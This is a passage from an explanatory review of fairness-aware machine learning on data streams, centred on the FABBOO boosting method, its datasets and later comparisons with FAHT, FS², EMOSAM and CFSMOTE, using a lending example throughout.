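Iosifidis and colleagues kept the Adult records in file order, but this hardly helps to imitate change over time, because the records all come from a single 1994 survey. The gap between men and women in the data varied between 15% and 25% from chunk to chunk, but chance alone would produce about that much variation. With some 670 men and 330 women in a chunk, random sampling can easily move the gap by five points either way. Zhang and Zhao later sorted the records by race to imitate drift. This creates an artificial change, as if a lender saw all the applicants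 of one race before any of another.

In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, including both 2019 methods' lead authors, reviewed 15 common datasets. The datasets were about 20 years old on average, and the researchers wrote that ones suited to sequential decisions were still scarce. They also ran a plain logistic regression on all 15. On KDD Census, it reached 94.7% accuracy but found only about a fifth of the high earners. On three other datasets, it gave everyone the same prediction, so its parity gap was zero and its balanced accuracy was 50%.

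Adult's $50,000 income cutoff is another weakness. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the dataset to the original census records and found more than 300 fairness papers that used it. The cutoff was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 89th percentile for women. Almost all the women in the data therefore fall below it, and a standard model is more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%), which is unusual for a disadvantaged group.

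Ding and colleagues then changed the income cutoff and reran three fairness methods, one for each place to intervene. Achieving parity reduced accuracy much more with a cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. They did not test the L3S methods, but the result is a reason to doubt that those methods would lose as little accuracy on other tasks as they did on Adult.

Ding and colleagues have since released better data, taken from the census for each year from 2014 to 2018, with more than 1.6 million people in the 2018 income task. When they trained models on 2014 data and tested them on later years, accuracy fell slightly but the parity gap barely changed, and models that satisfied parity in 2014 still did in 2018. They report similar results for their other prediction tasks and fairness criteria. This is evidence against the L3S premise that fairness needs constant correction, though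 it covers only four years. When they trained a model on one US state and tested it on another, the gap changed unpredictably, so a change in population can still make a model unfair.

For a lender, the closest match is the Bank Account Fraud suite, which Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) presented in *Turning the Tables*. It has six datasets, each with one million account applications spread over eight months, and includes each applicant's age, income and employment status. Fraud becomes more common in the later months, and some of the datasets contain deliberately added bias. However, the records are synthetic, produced by a generative model from a real bank's data to protect customers, and they give only the month of each application.

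Policing has real, dated records. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists a dataset of about a million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2020, with the time of each stop and the person's race, age and sex. *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments* (2022) used part of this dataset as a stream divided into ten-day periods.

A date on each record is not enough, though. *When to Retrain* (2026) screened five datasets for a shift that made a deployed model worse, and three did not pass. In one of those three, a set of 590,000 card transactions, 190 of 428 features had changed by the midpoint, but the model's performance did not consistently decline. A stream for testing fairness would have to pass a similar check and also record a protected attribute.

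Researchers have been slow to switch datasets. In *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) still reported a lack of suitable stream data and tested their method on Adult and KDD Census, each shuffled into ten random orders. The shuffling shows how much a result depends on the order of the records, but every order contains the same people.

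## What did FABBOO add, and how have the methods fared in later tests?

In 2021 Iosifidis and colleagues showed that FAHT can look fair because it hardly ever predicts the positive class. On New York police records, where the positive class is a felony, its parity gap was 0.0007, but it found 0.37% of the felonies. FABBOO, their online boosting method, is meant to fix this fault and another concerning time.

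Methods that correct each chunk of a stream separately can leave a small gap in each chunk, and the number of people affected adds up. Suppose a lender sees 400 women in every chunk and accepts them at a rate two percentage points below the men's. Then 8 fewer women get loans in each chunk than would at the men's rate, which comes to 800 women after 100 chunks. The overall gap in rates stays at about two points, because the rate over the whole stream is roughly an average of the rates in the chunks.

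### From AdaFair to FABBOO

FABBOO therefore uses cumulative fairness, a gap computed over everything so far. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi introduced the idea in 2019 with *AdaFair*, a boosting method for fixed datasets. Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers, called weak learners, and combines their votes. Each learner concentrates on the cases that the previous one got wrong. After every round, AdaFair measures the gap in the combined vote of all the learners so far. If the combined vote's rejection rate is 0.2 higher for qualified women than for qualified men, each qualified woman whom the latest learner rejected gets an extra 20% weight in the next round. Measuring only the latest learner's gap instead widened the difference between the groups' error rates by 52 percentage points on Adult and 45 on KDD Census. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi,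 2022) extended AdaFair to statistical parity and equal opportunity. On equal opportunity, AdaFair did about as well as FAE, an earlier ensemble from the same group.

In AdaFair, "so far" covers all the learners already built, while in FABBOO it covers all the decisions since the stream began. FABBOO uses 20 decision trees that replace their own branches when these start to perform badly. After predicting a case and receiving its true label, FABBOO makes two adjustments.

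It first gives rare cases more weight in training:

weight of a positive case = 1 / (2 × share of positives),

weight of a negative case = 1 / (2 × share of negatives).

If 20% of cases are positive, each positive case gets a weight of 2.5 and each negative case a weight of 0.625. In a set of 100 cases, the 20 positives then have a total weight of 50, as do the 80 negatives. FABBOO multiplies these weights by the ones that boosting assigns based on each case's difficulty.

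Since the rare class can change, FABBOO keeps a running estimate of each share:

new share = λ × old share + (1 − λ) × (1 if the new case belongs to the class, otherwise 0).

The authors set λ to 0.9, so the latest 22 cases supply 90% of the estimate, although they describe the method as monitoring the whole history. Each positive case also raises the estimated share of positives to at least 0.1 before FABBOO computes that case's weight, so the weight can never exceed 5. On KDD Census, where 6.2% of cases are positive, balancing the classes would require a weight of about 8. This may be one reason FABBOO still missed over a third of the high earners there. With a λ closer to 1, the estimate would draw on more of the history, but in the authors' synthetic streams it reacted too slowly when the rare class changed.

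The other adjustment concerns fairness. Suppose the lender has so far accepted 3,000 of 6,000 men and 1,800 of 4,000 women. FABBOO calculates how many more women it would have had to accept for equal rates:

shortfall = women so far × men's acceptance rate − women accepted so far = 4,000 × 0.5 − 1,800 = 200.

FABBOO then takes a window of up to 2,000 recent women whose true label was positive, and ranks those it wrongly rejected by the model's confidence that they were positive. The 200th woman's score becomes the new threshold for women. If her score is 0.41, FABBOO accepts every new woman who scores above 0.41, whether or not she is qualified, while men still need the usual 0.50. It repeats the calculation as decisions come in, so the threshold rises again as the shortfall shrinks. For equal opportunity, it counts only people whose true label is positive.

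This means that later applicants make up for what happened to earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply next, and the lender accepts half of the men. To bring the cumulative gap to zero, it has to accept 700 of the women. Women in this batch then have a 70% chance and men a 50% chance, and the women who gain are not the ones who lost out before. The authors justify the cumulative approach with American research on Black and white graduates, whose pay differed little at hiring but diverged over the years. In that example the same people bear the growing loss, but loan applicants are mostly different people each time, so the case for compensating later applicants is weaker.

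### The test on nine datasets

Iosifidis and colleagues tested FABBOO on eight real datasets and one synthetic one. They shuffled six of the real ones, which had no time order. The other two, Loan and the police records, had one. The averages over all nine, some of them calculated here from the published results for each dataset, are:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Size of parity gap |
|---|---|---|
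| FABBOO | 71.14% | 0.0066 |
| FABBOO without the class weights | 64.45% | 0.0097 |
| FABBOO correcting only the latest 1,000 cases | 61.99% | 0.0518 |
| Boosting with no correction | 63.70% | 0.0777 |
| C-SMOTE | 70.17% | 0.1346 |
| FAHT | 61.34% | 0.0628 |
| Massaging | 63.18% | 0.1981 |

C-SMOTE handles class imbalance but ignores fairness. It builds on SMOTE, which creates synthetic cases of the rare class by interpolating between similar real ones. C-SMOTE was nearly as accurate as FABBOO, but its gap was 20 times as large, so balancing the classes does not by itself make a model fair. The two reduced versions of FABBOO show that the class weights add almost seven points of balanced accuracy and the cumulative count keeps the gap small. However, the gap in the table is cumulative, which is what FABBOO controls, while FAHT and massaging aim at something else.

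The massaging result is hard to explain. Massaging left a larger gap than uncorrected boosting on all nine datasets. On Adult the gap was 0.2366, against 0.1783 with no correction, yet in 2019 massaging had cut the gap on the same dataset from 19% to 4%. The 2019 test used a nearest-neighbour classifier and kept the records in file order. The 2021 test combined massaging with an adaptive Hoeffding tree, shuffled the records and compared the result with a 20-tree ensemble. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute the large gaps to massaging's short memory. But small gaps within chunks cannot average to 0.24, so massaging must have left large gaps within the chunks. The choice of learner or a fault in the implementation seems a more likely cause.

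FABBOO did not win on Loan, the only lending data in time order:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMOTE | 69.17% | 0.0358 |
| Boosting with no correction | 68.71% | 0.0556 |
| FABBOO | 66.85% | 0.0317 |
| FAHT | 65.55% | −0.0034 |

On Loan, C-SMOTE was more accurate than FABBOO with almost the same gap, and FAHT nearly closed the gap but was 1.3 points less accurate than FABBOO. The classes in Loan are almost balanced, so FABBOO's weights had little imbalance to correct. It is less clear why FABBOO's gap stayed at 0.03 when the tolerance was 0.0001.

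### When a positive prediction does harm

In three of the nine datasets, the listed positive class is a bad outcome for the person (a felony, reoffending or a missed payment). Parity then requires a model to predict felonies at the same rate for women and men. If the model predicts fewer for women, FABBOO lowers the women's threshold, so more women are predicted to commit a felony. If the protected group gets more of these predictions than the other group, the gap is negative and FABBOO has no remedy, even though this is the situation a fairness method should correct.

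Treating the harmless outcome as the positive class would reverse the direction of the correction and change what equal opportunity measures. With felonies as the positive class, equal opportunity compares how many actual felonies the model finds in each group, but the more urgent question is how many people it wrongly flags. FABBOO can also target predictive equality, which compares wrongful flags across groups. The FABBOO paper omits those experiments on the grounds that the results resembled those for equal opportunity.

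### Criticisms and replies

FABBOO needs to know in advance which group to protect. Iosifidis and colleagues acknowledge that if it were set to protect women and men began to do worse, it could not lower the threshold for men. In *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes* (2022), L3S researchers Badar, Fisichella and colleagues built a classifier that can correct the gap whichever group is doing worse.

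Naive Bayes keeps running counts of how common each feature is among positive and negative cases, and combines them as if the features were independent. If women fall behind, the L3S method moves 0.1% of the negative women in its counts to the positive side at each step (2.2 out of 2,200, for example), and 0.1% of the positive men to the negative side. If men fall behind, it does the reverse. In the first case, being a woman gradually counts more in an applicant's favour, until the gap closes. On the Adult dataset, moving 1% at each step closed the gap at once but reduced balanced accuracy from 78.6% to 75.1%, while moving 0.01% had not stabilised the gap by the end of the stream.

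Badar and colleagues report a smaller parity gap than FABBOO's on all eight of their datasets and higher balanced accuracy on seven. However, they tuned their own method's settings by grid search and ran the rival methods with published settings. Much of the improvement is also unrelated to fairness. On Loan, uncorrected naive Bayes reached 77.8%, against 67.9% for FABBOO. The police results are doubtful because uncorrected boosting finds 98.8% of the positive cases in their paper but only 6% in the FABBOO paper, possibly because the two classes were swapped.

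A later L3S method, FAC-Fed, extends this work to federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. According to *A Retrospective of the Tutorial on Opportunities and Challenges* (Kulbach, Cazzonelli and colleagues, 2024), FAC-Fed monitors for drift and generates synthetic cases when the parity or equal-opportunity gap exceeds a threshold.

All these methods handle one protected attribute with two values, so they can miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four groups, and accepts 70 Black men, 70 white women, 30 Black women and 30 white men. The acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but Black women are accepted less than half as often as Black men. Iosifidis and colleagues note that the protected attribute could be a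 combination such as race and gender. FABBOO would still compare only two groups, so it would need several thresholds to handle all four. Arjun Roy and Ntoutsi have since worked on fairness for several attributes at once.

Lammers and colleagues object that post-processing can deliberately treat otherwise identical people differently because of their group. They measured how much predictions change when a person's recorded sex is switched. On the Adult dataset, FABBOO scored 30% when it aimed for parity and 8.5% when it aimed for equal opportunity, while FAHT scored only 1.3%. FABBOO's sensitivity to recorded sex is a real drawback, but a low score is weak evidence of fairness because other attributes can still act as proxies for sex. FAHT had the best score on this measure but the worst equal-opportunity gap in the test, at 22 points.

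### Later comparisons

Wenbin Zhang, first author of FAHT and a co-author of FABBOO, also worked on a successor called FS². In *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023) point out that SMOTE can make bias worse, because if most of the rare positive cases are men, most of the synthetic ones will be too. FS² sorts recent cases into clusters of similar people and discards the fifth that fit their cluster worst. It then creates synthetic cases within each cluster until both the classes and the groups are balanced.

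The paper wrongly lists FABBOO among the methods that rely on SMOTE. FABBOO reweights real cases and doesn't create synthetic ones. FS² had a smaller parity gap than FABBOO on all four datasets and higher balanced accuracy on three, for example 0.68 against 0.62 on the police data. Wang and colleagues also compared each method with a crude alternative that takes an uncorrected model and gives a growing share of people the same prediction, which narrows the gap but ruins accuracy. This is a good check for methods that look fair because they reject nearly everyone. FS² beat the crude alternative in 79% of comparisons, FABBOO in 58% and FAHT in 32%.

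However, some of the figures for the older methods look odd. On a bank marketing dataset with age as the protected attribute, FAHT has a balanced accuracy of 0.73, finds 52% of the positive cases and has a parity gap of 0.16. The FABBOO paper gives almost the same three figures for FAHT on Adult, a different dataset with a different protected attribute. Several results for a second dataset also resemble FABBOO's for Bank. This could be a coincidence, but the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

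Amarasinghe, Pham and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation for Fairness-Aware Self Adjusting Memory Classifiers in Data Streams*. Their method, EMOSAM, compares each new case with similar past ones and adjusts how much each feature counts towards similarity. When the parity gap starts to rise, a search algorithm looks for feature weights that give high accuracy and a small gap. They tested EMOSAM on six datasets, running it 30 times on each because the search involves chance.

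EMOSAM was more accurate than FABBOO on all six datasets, but FABBOO had the smaller gap on five. The difference was greatest on a Dutch census dataset, where EMOSAM reached 79% accuracy with a 27-point gap and FABBOO reached 71% with a 0.06-point gap. FAHT failed to run on two datasets. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that EMOSAM strikes a better balance, but its 27-point gap on the Dutch data is close to the 29.5 points already in that data. They also report plain accuracy, which puts FABBOO at a disadvantage because FABBOO gives more weight to the rare class. On the American census data, EMOSAM's 94.2% accuracy is about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everybody.

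The 2025 test by Lammers and colleagues at Bielefeld University is more informative because it reports balanced accuracy and several kinds of fairness. Their method, CFSMOTE, divides recent cases into four groups by sex and label and creates synthetic cases for groups that are too small. It also discards any case whose predicted label changes when the person's sex is switched. They ran FABBOO twice, once for each fairness goal. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the last three columns.

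| Dataset and method | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Effect of switching sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: CFSMOTE | 79.2 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Adult: FABBOO for equal opportunity | 78.8 | 18.3 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Adult: FABBOO for parity | 76.8 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 30.3 |
| Adult: FAHT | 70.6 | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| KDD Census: CFSMOTE | 83.0 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| KDD Census: FABBOO for equal opportunity | 80.7 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
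| KDD Census: FABBOO for parity | 80.3 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| KDD Census: FAHT | 59.5 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0.2 |

These results confirm two findings of the FABBOO paper. FABBOO's parity gap on Adult is 0.19 points, compared with 0.18 in the paper, and its balanced accuracy is within a point of the published figure. FAHT again misses most of the rare class, finding only 20% of the high earners in KDD Census.

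The results in the table also depend heavily on the fairness goal. FABBOO nearly eliminates whichever gap it is set to reduce, but on Adult, closing the parity gap leaves an equal-opportunity gap of 18 points. CFSMOTE has no explicit fairness target, and its parity gaps are slightly larger than those already in the data, which are 19.5 points on Adult and 7.6 on KDD Census. Lammers and colleagues consider this desirable where the difference between the groups is justified. A lender who distrusts the labels would have reason to prefer FABBOO set to reduce the parity gap, while one who trusts them could choose CFSMOTE or FABBOO set for equal opportunity. Neither dataset tests how well the methods work under drift.

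CFSMOTE works with River, an open-source library for learning from streams. Kulbach and colleagues report that the bank BNP Paribas has adopted River for uses including credit-risk scoring and fraud detection. This example concerns the library, not the fairness methods, but it shows that a bank already uses software in which such methods could run.
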